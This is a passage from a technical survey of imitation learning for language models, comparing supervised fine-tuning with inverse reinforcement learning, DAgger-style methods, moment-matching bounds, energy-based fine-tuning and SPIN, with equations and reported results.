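where $D^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance between distributions over whole answers. The factor $C$ is the price of misspecification that no amount of data removes. They prove the following:

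| Method | Factor $C$ | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| SFT's log loss, if the expert's token probabilities are at most a fixed multiple of the model's | Order $T$ | Practical |
| Any sum of separate losses for each token | At least order $T$ in the worst case | Any |
| Comparison of whole-answer probabilities between rival policies | Constant | Impractical |
| The same comparison in blocks of $K$ tokens, for linear models with two possible tokens | Order $T/K$ | Polynomial for fixed $K$, but rises steeply with $K$ |

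If the best available model has $D^2 = 0.0001$, its gap on a score between 0 and 1 is at most $\sqrt{0.0001} = 0.01$. With $C = 500$, the learned model's gap is guaranteed only to be at most $\sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.22$.

Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge an important weakness in their lower bound for token-level losses. In their construction, the best model's squared distance from the expert is only $2^{-T}$, so the error is negligible even after multiplication by $T$. However, they also give cases where SFT's own loss amplifies larger errors. The lower bound isn't specific to offline training, since it also applies to some algorithms that query the expert, including a predecessor of DAgger that trains one policy per step. Whether other interactive methods can avoid it is an open question.

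With the constant-factor method, a learner can in principle avoid this kind of compounding error without on-policy training. The method compares each candidate policy with the rival that explains the demonstrations better, and it limits how much any single answer can count. In the example above, it would choose A. The comparison resembles the contest between policy and reward in inverse RL, but it uses only the fixed demonstrations, without rollouts or further queries to the expert.

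The contest takes too much computation to run in practice. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, even for simple linear models, no polynomial-time algorithm given only the expert's answers can achieve a factor as small as $e^{(\log T)^{1-c}}$ for any constant $c > 0$, provided that a standard problem in cryptography is as hard as researchers believe. Such factors grow more slowly than any power of $T$, so the result doesn't rule out a factor such as $\sqrt{T}$. It also doesn't apply when the learner has access to the expert's token probabilities, as a student model often does when its teacher is another model.

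### Whether a model can take back a token

On-policy training is mainly supposed to teach a model how to return to the expert's path after leaving it. A drifting car can steer back to the middle of the road, but a language model can only append tokens. Cundy and Ermon (2023) point out in *SequenceMatch* that after an out-of-place token there may be no continuation that resembles the training data, however strongly the training encourages one.

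How much this matters depends on the reward. If the aim is text that could have come from the expert, one bad token can spoil the whole answer, so $u$ is of order $T$, as in the CLIFF problem. If only the final result counts, the model can write that the last step was wrong and redo it. The mistake stays in the text, but correcting it takes only a few extra tokens.

Cundy and Ermon removed the restriction by giving the model a backspace action that deletes the previous token. To teach the model to use it, they inserted random tokens into some demonstrations, each followed by a backspace. They also replaced the SFT loss with one that compares the demonstrations with samples from the model and penalizes text unlike the data more heavily than the SFT loss does.

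They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 5,000 arithmetic questions in various number bases, and the new method beat SFT. When they started its answers with wrong digits, it deleted them in all four published examples, though it didn't always go on to the right answer. On ordinary web text they used MAUVE, a score that compares generated text with human text and has a maximum of 1:

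| Training | MAUVE |
|---|---|
| SFT | 0.85 ± 0.03 |
| SFT with backspace | 0.84 ± 0.02 |
| SFT with a penalty on repetition | 0.89 ± 0.02 |
| SequenceMatch | 0.91 ± 0.02 |

The backspace didn't help a model trained with the usual loss, so the ability to undo a mistake isn't enough unless training also teaches the model when to use it. The table has no run with the new loss but without the backspace, so it doesn't show how much the loss achieves alone. The new loss is a version of IQLearn, which has an implicit reward, and SequenceMatch also draws samples from the model, so its advantage over SFT doesn't favor either explanation of inverse RL's success.

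A model can also learn to correct itself in writing. In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) let a student model reason until a teacher model assigns too low a probability to the student's latest step. The teacher then continues from the last point where the student was on track. The training text keeps the student's wrong steps, followed by a transition and the teacher's correction. Students trained this way did about 3% better on average on reasoning tasks. The final stage is ordinary fine-tuning on these texts, so SFT can teach recovery if its data contains mistakes and their corrections. Polished demonstrations rarely contain either, and Wang and colleagues needed the student's own rollouts to find the mistakes worth including.

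### Measurements of error accumulation

Early measurements disagreed. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found that training on human prefixes but generating from the model's own reduced quality only slightly, and that the reduction did not grow with the length of the prefix. The models tended to recover from distorted text. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, found that errors do accumulate and make the text worse. They also explained that perplexity, the standard measure of fit, does not reveal this accumulation because it is calculated from the average loss per token on human text, and so does not measure what a model does after its own mistakes.

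Both studies predate models that reason at length before answering. In a popular argument about newer models, the AI researcher Yann LeCun says that if each token is wrong with probability $e$, the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct falls as $(1-e)^n$. The 2025 paper *Beyond Exponential Decay* objects that this holds only if errors are independent, which they aren't when a model can look back over its own output.

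 Dependence can work in either direction, and *Beyond Exponential Decay* cites evidence that error rates sometimes fall partway through a sequence.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured the dependence directly. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

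A constant error rate could produce that result, but the error rate rose over time. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The more errors they inserted, the more new ones the model made. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history but also got worse after one with errors.

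This is the clearest evidence that errors compound in text, but better next-token prediction might not prevent the compounding. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models are continuing a text in the most likely way, as they were trained to do in pretraining, and a text full of errors is likely to contain more.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before each answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause. On-policy training could explain the result, since these models had gone through reinforcement learning, which trains on the model's own outputs. But their earlier reasoning was also absent from the history, and they didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Removing the history from models without such reasoning also reduced the effect.

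Later work suggests that whether errors accumulate depends heavily on the task. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models kept an accurate count, whereas those tested by Sinha and colleagues had failed to keep a running total. Each step only added one, and the model wrote the count down and read it back every time. The paper also cites an experiment with 196 dependent tool calls, in which models lost track of the round number when they had not written it down. Another study it cites found that models that took a wrong turn in a conversation did not recover.

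*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter teacher finish mathematics answers that a 0.6-billion-parameter student had begun. The teacher's accuracy fell toward the student's as the student's part grew, as in the similar experiment in *O²PD*. Consistent with this, training the student on only the first 30% of each of its answers worked about as well as training it on whole answers, while training it on only the last 30% taught it very little. The outcome of a long answer is often settled before the end, so corrections there come too late to change it.

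Wang and colleagues found that as answers get longer, a student's predictions on its own text differ more from its predictions on the teacher's text, and that the teacher's predictions show the same pattern. This is weaker evidence of accumulating error, because two correct solutions to a problem would also diverge as they got longer.

If late states are hard to recover from, a learner may not need to train on all the states it reaches. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, using models that call tools over several turns. The student wrote its own next action, but the earlier turns came from the teacher's recorded attempts, and training concentrated on the early turns. This roughly matched distillation on the student's own full attempts on search tasks, and did better on mathematics when the student was much weaker than the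 teacher. Liao and colleagues attribute the difference to the teacher's guidance becoming less reliable the more a weak student's history differs from what the teacher would have written.

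## What a learned reward adds in moment-matching theory

DAgger requires an expert who can continue the model's own text, but a developer with a fixed set of human demonstrations has no such expert to ask. Swamy and colleagues derived bounds on what a learner can guarantee with and without access to such an expert. These bounds are the best theoretical argument for learning a reward.

### Three kinds of moments

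A learner doesn't have to know the true reward $r$ to do as well as the expert. Let $J(\pi)$ now be the expected total reward (rather than cost) of policy $\pi$ over $T$ steps, with each step's reward between −1 and 1. The imitation gap is then $J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)$. Suppose we have a set of functions of states and actions that includes $r$. The expected value of each function is called a moment. If the learner's moments all equal the expert's, then their expected rewards are equal too, and the gap is zero. For example, if a model's answers contain as many correct sums and as many apologies as the expert's, they will score the same under any reward that is a weighted total of the two counts.

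The functions can score single steps, as $r$ does. Or they can be Q-values, which score an action by the total reward that follows if a given policy chooses all the later actions. Q-values also leave a choice about where to compare the learner with the expert, in the expert's states or in the learner's. This gives three options, and Swamy and colleagues write each as a game in which an adversary picks a function $f$ to make the payoff large and the learner picks $\pi$ to make it small:

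$$U_1(\pi,f) = \frac1T\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\sum_{t=1}^T f(s_t,a_t) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi^*}\sum_{t=1}^T f(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

$$U_2(\pi,f) = \frac1T\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi^*}\sum_{t=1}^T\big(f(s_t,\pi) - f(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

$$U_3(\pi,f) = \frac1T\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\sum_{t=1}^T\big(f(s_t,a_t) - f(s_t,\pi^*)\big)$$

Here $\tau$ is a complete sequence of states and actions, and $f$ acts as a penalty. $f(s,\pi)$ is the average penalty over the actions that $\pi$ might take in state $s$. $U_1$ compares whole rollouts with whole demonstrations. $U_2$ uses only the expert's states, so stored demonstrations are enough to compute it. $U_3$ requires the expert's actions in states that the learner reached.

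| Moments | Rollouts needed | Expert queries needed | Bound on the gap, up to a constant | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward ($U_1$) | Yes | No | $\epsilon T$ | GAIL |
| Off-policy Q-value ($U_2$) | No | No | $\epsilon T^2$ | Behavioral cloning |
| On-policy Q-value ($U_3$) | Yes | Yes | $u\epsilon T$ | DAgger |

A learner that copies the expert perfectly reduces all of these payoffs to zero. Real learners copy the expert imperfectly, and $\epsilon$ is the largest payoff that any $f$ in the set can still achieve.

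### Deriving the bounds

Swamy and colleagues rescale the functions so that payoffs in the three games are comparable. In the reward game, the adversary's set contains $-r/2$. Putting that function into $U_1$ gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \;=\; 2T\,U_1(\pi,-r/2) \;\le\; 2T\max_f U_1(\pi,f) \;\le\; 2\epsilon T.$$

The off-policy bound takes one more step, the performance difference lemma. This is the decomposition behind DAgger's bound of $uT\epsilon$ with the roles reversed, so that the expert takes the first $t$ steps and the learner finishes the task. Each increase in $t$ now replaces one learner action with one expert action, in a state that the expert reached. Adding up the changes gives

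$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi^*}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(Q^\pi_t(s_t,a_t) - Q^\pi_t(s_t,\pi)\big),$$

where $Q^\pi_t$ is the expected total reward from step $t$ on if the learner makes all the later choices. A Q-value adds up as many as $T$ rewards, so it can lie anywhere between $-T$ and $T$, and the rescaled function in the set is $-Q^\pi/2T$. The gap therefore equals $2T^2\,U_2(\pi,-Q^\pi/2T)$, which is at most $2\epsilon T^2$.

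The extra factor of $T$ comes from having no rollouts. In the reward game, $f$ scores one step at a time, and the rollout contains the consequences of each mistake. Without rollouts, $f$ itself has to account for all the consequences, so its range is $T$ times wider and the same relative error produces a performance gap $T$ times as large.

In CLIFF, where one wrong action is permanent, the learner that falls on the first of 500 steps with probability 0.5 loses 250 steps on average. In the off-policy game, the adversary can penalize only the wrong action at the top, for a payoff of $0.5/500 = 0.001$. In the reward game, it can also penalize every step spent at the bottom, which raises the payoff to 0.5. A learner with a reward-game payoff of 0.001 would fall in one rollout in a thousand and lose half a step on average.

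These comparisons hold $\epsilon$ fixed as $T$ grows. Foster and colleagues showed that the per-token error of SFT can shrink as answers get longer if the model can represent the expert, in which case the quadratic bound no longer implies quadratic growth. So the case for reward matching is strongest when the model cannot represent the expert.

### The reward as a stand-in for the expert

The linear bound has two requirements, and each side of the dispute can cite one in its favor. The learner has to generate rollouts, because $U_1$ contains an average over them. The adversary's set also has to contain the true reward $r$, or the learner could match the expert on every function in the set and still do badly on $r$.

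The adversary never has to identify the true reward $r$. The bound holds because the gap between learner and expert under $r$ can't be larger than the gap under the worst function in the set. Once the learner matches the expert exactly, every function gives a payoff of zero, so the adversary's final choice can be arbitrary. In this theory, a learned reward is useful during training even if it is nothing like the true reward.

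The learned reward replaces expert queries during training. If a model makes a sign error, DAgger queries the expert for how to continue. A discriminator can't provide that continuation, but it can give a low score to text that the expert wouldn't have produced, including text unlike any demonstration. Reinforcement learning must then find by trial and error which earlier token to change, or which later one repairs the damage. A low score is much less informative than an expert's label, but it requires no human time.

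The learned reward has one advantage over the expert. Its bound doesn't contain $u$, so it stays linear in the length of the task even when mistakes are permanent. If the learner falls off a cliff, expert labels collected at the bottom are useless, but a low reward there still teaches it not to fall. However, a small $\epsilon$ may be very hard to reach in such problems, because here too the learner's error rate has to fall as the task gets longer.

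The search is also harder when matching rewards than when matching Q-values. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a tree in which every action leads to a new state. Text has the same structure, since every token leads to a new prefix. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a ten-token answer, matching Q-values means choosing among 50,000 options ten times, or 500,000 options in all. Matching rewards can mean choosing among all $50{,}000^{10} \approx 10^{47}$ answers at once. A pretrained model already rules out nearly all of them, but the difficulty of the search may still be part of the reason Wulfmeier and colleagues needed an SFT checkpoint to stabilize GAIL.

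Rollouts can be necessary even with unlimited demonstrations if the expert has information that the learner lacks. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with five levers, one of which is right for the whole episode. The expert knows which one, while the learner gets only noisy feedback after each pull. In the demonstrations, earlier pulls are good evidence about the right lever. A learner trained offline treats its own pulls as the same kind of evidence, so a random first pull can lead it to keep pulling the wrong lever. In one setting it was right only a fifth of the time, even after 2,000 steps. A learner that didn't treat its own pulls as evidence matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. Both learners were formulas rather than trained networks, but the paper also proves that, under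 suitable conditions, rollouts are enough without querying the expert. A language model could make the same mistake by guessing a fact that the human author knew, then continuing as though the author had written the guess.

### When the critic misses what matters

It is hard to ensure that the adversary's set contains the true reward. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in Python programs, using 22,000 human fixes as demonstrations. The discriminator was a second copy of the starting model with a classification head. When the discriminator's score was the only reward, the model learned to make small edits like a human programmer's, but its accuracy did not improve. A reward that combined the score with unit tests raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits small.

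Damani and colleagues' explanation is that the demonstrations show the size of an edit directly but its correctness only implicitly. If the discriminator had learned to recognize correct fixes, its score would have worked as a verifier. A 32-billion-parameter discriminator apparently did learn something similar in Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues' arithmetic task. The tasks differ too much to attribute this to the discriminator's size, but a critic can't replace an expert who detects errors unless it can detect them too.

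A critic can also help by leaving out differences that don't matter. *Adversarial Moment-Matching Distillation of Large Language Models* (Jia, 2024) applies the Q-value bounds to a student model whose teacher can be queried, and trains one critic on the teacher's answers and another on the student's. It shows that, for critics of limited size, both bounds are no larger than the total variation distance between student and teacher, which some distillation methods minimize directly. Making that distance small is therefore enough to make the bounds small, but it may not be necessary.

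Swamy and colleagues give a toy example of a drone learning to fly through a forest from an expert who sometimes passes a tree on the left and sometimes on the right. DAgger learns the average action and flies into the tree, while a learner whose critic checks only whether it swerves avoids the tree. This benefit comes from the critic, not from rollouts, so an offline method could have it too. A language model wouldn't average in this way, because it can give probability to both options.

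### Which part of the objective matters in control tasks

Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, investigated why inverse RL beats cloning in simulated control. They noted that cloning's objective matches only the expert's actions in given states, while inverse RL's also matches how often the expert visits each state. They also noted that cloning minimizes forward KL, while AIRL, a close relative of GAIL, minimizes reverse KL, which penalizes a learner for doing things the expert doesn't.

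To separate the two, they built a version of AIRL called FAIRL that aims at forward KL. Write $\rho^*$ and $\rho_\pi$ for how often the expert and the learner visit each state, or each pair of state and action. The divergence splits into two terms:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho^*(s,a)\,\|\,\rho_\pi(s,a)\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\rho^*(s)\,\|\,\rho_\pi(s)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^*}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

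The last term is the cloning loss, so FAIRL's objective adds only state matching. If the direction of the divergence explained the advantage of inverse RL, FAIRL should do about as badly as cloning.

It did about as well as AIRL. The average returns over three random seeds, with each policy taking its most likely action, were:

| | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, 4 demonstrations | −62 | 82 | 1,804 | 1,435 |
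| AIRL, 4 demonstrations | 8,043 | 6,024 | 3,979 | 3,393 |
| FAIRL, 4 demonstrations | 7,924 | 6,607 | 4,297 | 3,379 |
| Cloning, 32 demonstrations | 872 | 147 | 726 | 2,253 |
| AIRL, 32 demonstrations | 8,347 | 5,984 | 4,433 | 3,425 |
| FAIRL, 32 demonstrations | 8,302 | 6,365 | 4,807 | 3,428 |
| DAgger | 8,418 | 6,978 | 4,874 | 3,460 |

DAgger scored only slightly higher than AIRL and FAIRL, although the expert labeled 8,000 new states for it in each of 200 rounds, 1.6 million in total. The other two methods made no queries, so in these tasks the learned reward was a very good substitute for the expert.

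The size of cloning's deficit is less reliable. Following earlier work, Ghasemipour and colleagues kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration, which left cloning very little data. In Swamy and colleagues' control experiments, cloning reached the expert's level once it had enough data, though on HalfCheetah it needed far more than their reward-matching method. Ghasemipour and colleagues also chose checkpoints by their true return, which a real imitator couldn't measure. That probably helps adversarial methods most, because their performance tends to fluctuate during training.

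FAIRL's reward penalizes behavior that the expert shows more often than the learner, while AIRL's reward favors it. If $h = \log(\rho^*/\rho_\pi)$, AIRL's reward is $h$ and FAIRL's is $-h\,e^{h}$, so the two always have opposite signs. When the expert does something twice as often as the learner, AIRL's reward is about +0.69 and FAIRL's about −1.39. Ghasemipour and colleagues chose FAIRL's formula because its average over the learner's behavior equals minus the forward KL. They suggest that it makes the learner start in regions the expert rarely visits and work inward. FAIRL was harder to tune than AIRL, but its policies were as good. Its reward is hard to describe as a recovered reward, and presumably it works only because the discriminator keeps adapting to the learner.

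The experiment doesn't separate rollouts from rewards, since AIRL and FAIRL use both. Nor does its conclusion transfer directly to text. A state in text is the entire prefix, so the chain rule from the previous section applies to it. If $\ell_t$ is the expected KL divergence at token $t$ on the expert's prefixes, FAIRL's objective for answers of length $T$ becomes

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1)\,\ell_t.$$

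This is the SFT loss with more weight on early tokens, and a developer can compute it from the demonstrations, up to a constant, without rollouts or a discriminator. If reward matching helps language models, the benefit must come from something else, such as a different divergence or a critic restricted to certain features.

### Matching fixed features in language models

*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) introduced energy-based fine-tuning, which takes the second route. A frozen copy of the starting model turns each text into a feature vector $\phi$, taken from the frozen model's activations at three depths. Training then adjusts the trainable model to make the average features of its continuations match those of the reference text.

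No discriminator is necessary because the best critic has a formula. Suppose the adversary can use only functions of the form $w\cdot\phi(y)$ with $\|w\|\le 1$. For a given prompt, let $\mu^*$ be the average features of the expert's continuations and $\mu_\theta$ those of the model's. The most revealing $w$ points along the difference between them, and the payoff is $\|\mu_\theta-\mu^*\|$. Jelassi and colleagues minimize the square of this distance. In the basic form of the method, one update goes as follows:

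1. Cut a training text at every eighth token, so that each cut provides a prefix and the eight tokens $y$ that really follow.
2. Sample $n=4$ continuations $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_n$ of eight tokens from the current model at each cut.
3. Compute the features of each continuation together with its prefix.
4. Give each continuation the reward
$$r_j = 2\,\phi(\hat y_j)\cdot\phi(y) - \frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{k\ne j}\phi(\hat y_j)\cdot\phi(\hat y_k).$$
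5. Make continuations with high rewards likelier, optionally adding some of the ordinary SFT loss.

The first part of the reward favors continuations that resemble the reference, and the second penalizes those that resemble the model's other samples. AdRIL, a reward-matching algorithm for control by Swamy and colleagues, uses a reward of nearly the same form, which is similarity to the demonstrations minus similarity to the learner's past rollouts. AdRIL beat GAIL in every environment they tested.

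Jelassi and colleagues compared their method with SFT and with reinforcement learning against a checker, which ran unit tests for code and measured overlap with a reference for translation. The models had 1.5 billion parameters for code and 1 billion for translation. These are the best results for each method:

| | Starting model | SFT | Training against a checker | Energy-based fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
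| Code from instructions: problems solved | 48.4% | 48.3% | 53.5% | 54.8% |
| Held-out SFT loss | 0.338 | 0.289 | 0.774 | 0.207 |
| Feature-matching loss | 0.361 | 0.315 | 0.442 | 0.258 |
| Raw code: problems solved | 47.3% | 50.4% | No checker | 54.8% |
| Held-out SFT loss | 0.631 | 0.501 | No checker | 0.499 |
| Feature-matching loss | 0.369 | 0.321 | No checker | 0.320 |
| Translation quality (COMET score) | 0.644 | 0.717 | 0.697 | 0.725 |

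Energy-based fine-tuning solved more problems than SFT without running unit tests. It also generalized better from Python, the only language in the training data, to eight other programming languages, where it solved 52.4% of problems, compared with 46.5% for SFT and 50.6% for the starting model. On instruction data, it reached a lower SFT loss than SFT did, even in runs that left out the SFT term. The comparison isn't matched for computation, though. One pass over the instruction data took half an hour with SFT and about 36 hours with energy-based fine-tuning, in code that Jelassi and colleagues call under-optimized.

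The ablations suggest that the critic can work with features that capture little about what makes code good. Replacing the feature network's weights with random ones hurt performance only modestly, and a 7-billion-parameter feature network did no better than the default. It mattered more to read the features at the last token instead of averaging over all tokens, and to rescale them so that a few directions don't dominate. The penalty for resembling the model's other samples also mattered. When Jelassi and colleagues removed it along with the SFT term, the held-out SFT loss rose during training and the model solved fewer problems. The gains held at larger model sizes, with accuracy on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, rising from about 35% to 49% at 1.5 billion parameters and from 55% to 69% at 7 billion.

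These results fit the theory's view of the reward as a training device. The critic changes with the prompt and the model's current samples, and computing it requires a reference continuation, so no reward remains after training that could score answers to a new prompt. But the results don't show that the model learned to recover from its own errors. Every rollout started from reference text and lasted eight tokens (four in translation), so the model never trained on a state more than a few tokens away from the expert's. Feature matching did improve on continuations much longer than the training rollouts.

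It is less clear that better moment matching caused the gains. On raw code, energy-based fine-tuning's solve rate was 4.4 points higher than SFT's, yet its feature-matching loss on held-out text was practically the same. Wiliński and colleagues measured the distance between the model's answers and the demonstrations across the features in their reward. In three runs that continued from an SFT model, that distance grew during inverse RL, from 0.0075 to 0.0236 in the most extreme case, even though judged quality improved. Closer agreement with the demonstrations on those features therefore can't explain the improvement.

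## Whether the model's own samples can add information

In the moment-matching bounds, rollouts and a learned reward replace an expert who answers queries. It is not obvious how they can, since inverse RL has only the demonstrations it started with. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that sampling from the model can't reveal anything new about the expert, and that passing the data through a reward model can only lose information. They then investigate why training with a reward model still works better in practice than training directly on the data.

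### The data-processing argument

Let $W$ be whatever the developer wants to learn about the expert, let $D$ be the dataset, and let $Z$ be anything computed from $D$, such as a reward model, a batch of rollouts or their scores. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, is

$$I(W;Z) \;\le\; I(W;D),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose no demonstration bears on whether the expert would recommend surgery for a certain injury. The model can write a thousand recommendations and the reward model can score them all, but the scores depend on the same demonstrations. If they correctly favor surgery, the grounds for it were already in the demonstrations or in the model's pretraining.

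The inequality applies only when no outside information enters the process. It doesn't apply to DAgger, where an expert labels the new states, or to training against unit tests, where the test results add information. A discriminator that starts from a larger pretrained network than the policy also brings in outside knowledge. The 32-billion-parameter discriminator in Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues' arithmetic task may have done this.

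*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more basic limit. The inequality assumes a learner with unlimited computation, which gains nothing from seeing a calculation carried out because it could have done the calculation itself. A real learner can gain a lot from seeing it. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page and determine which moves are best, but the program AlphaZero, which had no human games to learn from, needed thousands of hours of computation to turn those rules into strong play.

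Finzi and colleagues also trained language models to predict the result of running simple rules on a row of 64 binary cells for 48 steps. The starting row and the rule completely determine the result, so it contains no new information in the classical sense. The models learned to predict the result almost at once under one rule, made no progress under another, and kept improving under a third, where they learned a lot of structure. Computation therefore sometimes produces something worth learning.

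Working out which answers a reward favors also takes a long calculation, and rollouts can do part of it. So the data-processing argument rules out rollouts adding new facts about the expert, but it leaves open whether they make the existing facts easier to use.

### When the reward route and direct training agree

The puzzle is harder to resolve because Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the two routes produce the same model. Their main theorem concerns preference data, in which each prompt comes with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. Both routes use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability of preferring $y^+$ as $\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))$, where $\sigma(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$. The reward route fits $r$ to the preferences and then runs reinforcement learning on it. The direct route has no separate reward model and uses the policy's log-probability,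 $\log\pi(y\mid x)$, in place of $r(x,y)$.

The theorem assumes the following:

- The two classes match, so that the possible rewards are exactly the functions $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ for policies $\pi$ in the policy class.
- Both routes fit the same preferences by maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model.
- Every optimization is exact, including the reinforcement learning.
- There is no reference policy. The reinforcement learning step maximizes expected reward plus the policy's entropy (a measure of how spread out its answers are), with equal weight on each.
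- Each optimum is unique. (This only simplifies the proof, which otherwise shows that the sets of optima are the same.)

It makes no assumption about how many preferences there are or which answers they cover. The proof is short:

1. Both routes begin by minimizing the same loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same function. If the direct route returns $\hat\pi$, the fitted reward is $\hat r(x,y)=\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)$.
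2. The reinforcement learning step then maximizes $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)]$ plus the entropy of $\pi$, which equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$.
3. That expression is largest, at zero, when $\pi=\hat\pi$. The reward route has returned to the policy that the direct route found in one step.

A second theorem adds a reference policy, as developers do in practice. It requires one more assumption, that the policy class contains both the best possible policy with the reference and the best possible policy without it.

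SFT and maximum-likelihood inverse RL both look for the policy that makes the demonstrations most likely, but inverse RL also requires that policy to be the best one for some reward. If every policy in the class meets that requirement, and the class contains each reward's best policy, the two methods solve the same problem.

### SPIN and its linear form

SPIN, short for self-play fine-tuning, is a useful test of the argument because it uses the model's own samples and starts from demonstrations. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, begin with a model that has already been through SFT. In each iteration, a frozen copy $\pi_t$ of the latest model, called the opponent, writes an answer $y'$ to every prompt. The model then trains to prefer the demonstration $y$ to $y'$ by minimizing

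$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right],\qquad \ell(m)=\log(1+e^{-m}).$$

The quantity in the large brackets is how much more the model favors the demonstration than the opponent does. The constant $\lambda$ controls how far the model moves in one iteration. The new model then becomes the opponent for the next iteration.

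In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the prompt is a question about how commuters in Southampton usually travel. The demonstration answer includes a disclaimer about having no current data and gives buses as the traditional choice. The SFT model instead gives exact, apparently made-up percentages for cars, public transport, bikes and walking. After SPIN training, the model's answer no longer includes them.

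Now replace the logistic loss $\ell$ with the linear loss $-m$, set $\lambda=1$, and let the current model write the answers instead of a frozen copy. Swamy and colleagues prove that this version has the same expected gradient as SFT. The opponent's log-probabilities don't depend on $\theta$, so they drop out, and with the samples treated as fixed data the gradient is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal D}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big].$$

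The first term is the SFT gradient. The second is

$$\sum_{y'}\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}=\nabla\sum_{y'}\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)=\nabla 1=0.$$

Probabilities always add up to 1, so the sum can't change. This proof needs no assumption about the reward or policy class.

Take a prompt with two possible answers, A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and a model with a single adjustable weight $z$, where $\pi(A)=\sigma(z)$. The derivative of $\log\pi(A)$ with respect to $z$ is $1-0.7=0.3$, and that of $\log\pi(B)$ is $-0.7$. Averaged over the model's own answers, the extra term is

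$$0.7\times 0.3-0.3\times 0.7=0.$$

The model writes A more often than B, but each push against A is smaller than each push against B, so the pushes cancel.

### Where SPIN departs from SFT

The cancellation holds only on average. If the expert always answers A, SFT raises $z$ at a rate of 0.3. With a single sample, linear SPIN raises it at a rate of $0.3-0.3=0$ when the sample is A and $0.3+0.7=1$ when it is B. The average is still $0.7\times0+0.3\times1=0.3$, but individual updates are much noisier.

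A frozen opponent breaks the cancellation altogether. Suppose the expert answers A 80% of the time. SFT's rate is $0.8-\pi(A)$, so it stops when the model also reaches 80%. If the samples keep coming from the old model, the extra term is $0.7-\pi(A)$, and linear SPIN's rate is

$$\big(0.8-\pi(A)\big)-\big(0.7-\pi(A)\big)=0.1,$$

wherever the model has got to. The push never stops, and $\pi(A)$ heads toward 1. Chen and colleagues rejected the linear loss for this reason, since its value has no lower limit.

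The logistic loss solves the problem by reducing a pair's weight as its margin grows. At the start of an iteration, the model and the opponent are identical, so every margin is zero and every pair has the same weight. In expectation, SPIN's first update is therefore a rescaled SFT update. When a pair's margin later reaches 3, its weight is about 5% of the maximum possible, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model still fails to separate.

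Even so, SPIN and SFT have the same ideal destination. Chen and colleagues prove that if the model class is rich enough and the optimization is exact, one iteration gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{expert}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=1$ this is the expert's distribution, which also minimizes SFT's loss. A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter step toward it, and a smaller one overshoots. Any lasting advantage of SPIN over SFT must therefore come from limited data, limited model capacity or incomplete optimization.

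They started from a 7-billion-parameter SFT model and used 50,000 of the prompts and answers from its original SFT data. Over several iterations, the model's average on six standard benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, while second and third passes of SFT over the full dataset added less than one point. Training longer against the first opponent gave a worse result than moving on to a second one. So the model's own samples helped, and they helped more when the developers replaced them at least once.

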